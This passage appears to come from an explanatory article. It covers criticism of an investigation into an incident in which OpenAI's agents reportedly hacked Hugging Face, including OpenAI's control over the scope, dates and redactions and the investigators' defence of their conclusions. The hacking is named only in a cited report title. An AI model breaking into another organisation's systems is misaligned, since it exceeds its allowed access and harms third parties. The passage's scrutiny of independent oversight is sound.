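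Critics object that OpenAI had too much control over an investigation of its own conduct. It set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the published report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Critics add that investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

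Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this last point. They write that they knew their work might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions on the questions they were allowed to examine. They accepted no payment apart from the API credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it in the report. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and providing more data each time, which led them to revise the report substantially.

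Readers can check only a little of this. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators therefore had to paraphrase many of the others, sometimes without being sure what the agent had meant.
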